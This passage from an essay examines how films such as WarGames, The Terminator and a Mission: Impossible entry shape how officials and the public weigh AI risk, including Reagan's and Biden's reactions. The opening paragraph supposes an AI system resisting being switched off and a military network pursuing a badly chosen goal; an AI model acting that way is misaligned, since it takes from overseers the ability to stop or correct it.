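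Comparisons with film computers can make a serious risk easy to dismiss. If a researcher warns that an AI system might resist being switched off, a listener who pictures a robot with glowing red eyes may conclude that the warning is science fiction. Officials can make the same association. In 2020, Will Roper, then in charge of Air Force purchasing, joked that "Skynet is out" while discussing a new name for a battle management network. The joke was harmless, but joking about Skynet is easier than asking what such a network would do with a badly chosen goal.

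*The Nation* takes the opposite view, that the films are early warnings. It calls *WarGames* prophetic and uses Skynet to explain why people should worry about connecting military computers to one another. Reagan's question to Vessey supports this view, since a technical report on network security would probably not have reached him at Camp David. Forty years later, also at Camp David, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about before he signed an order on AI safety in October 2023. Officials were already working on the order, so the film can have had only a small effect.

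Neither The Nation nor Eshelman and Derrick measured how films change what people believe. The influence probably depends on the film. *WarGames* led Reagan to ask a question that a general could investigate in a week. An official who remembers only *The Terminator* is more likely to ask whether a system is conscious than whether anyone has tried switching it off, and nobody knows how to test for consciousness.
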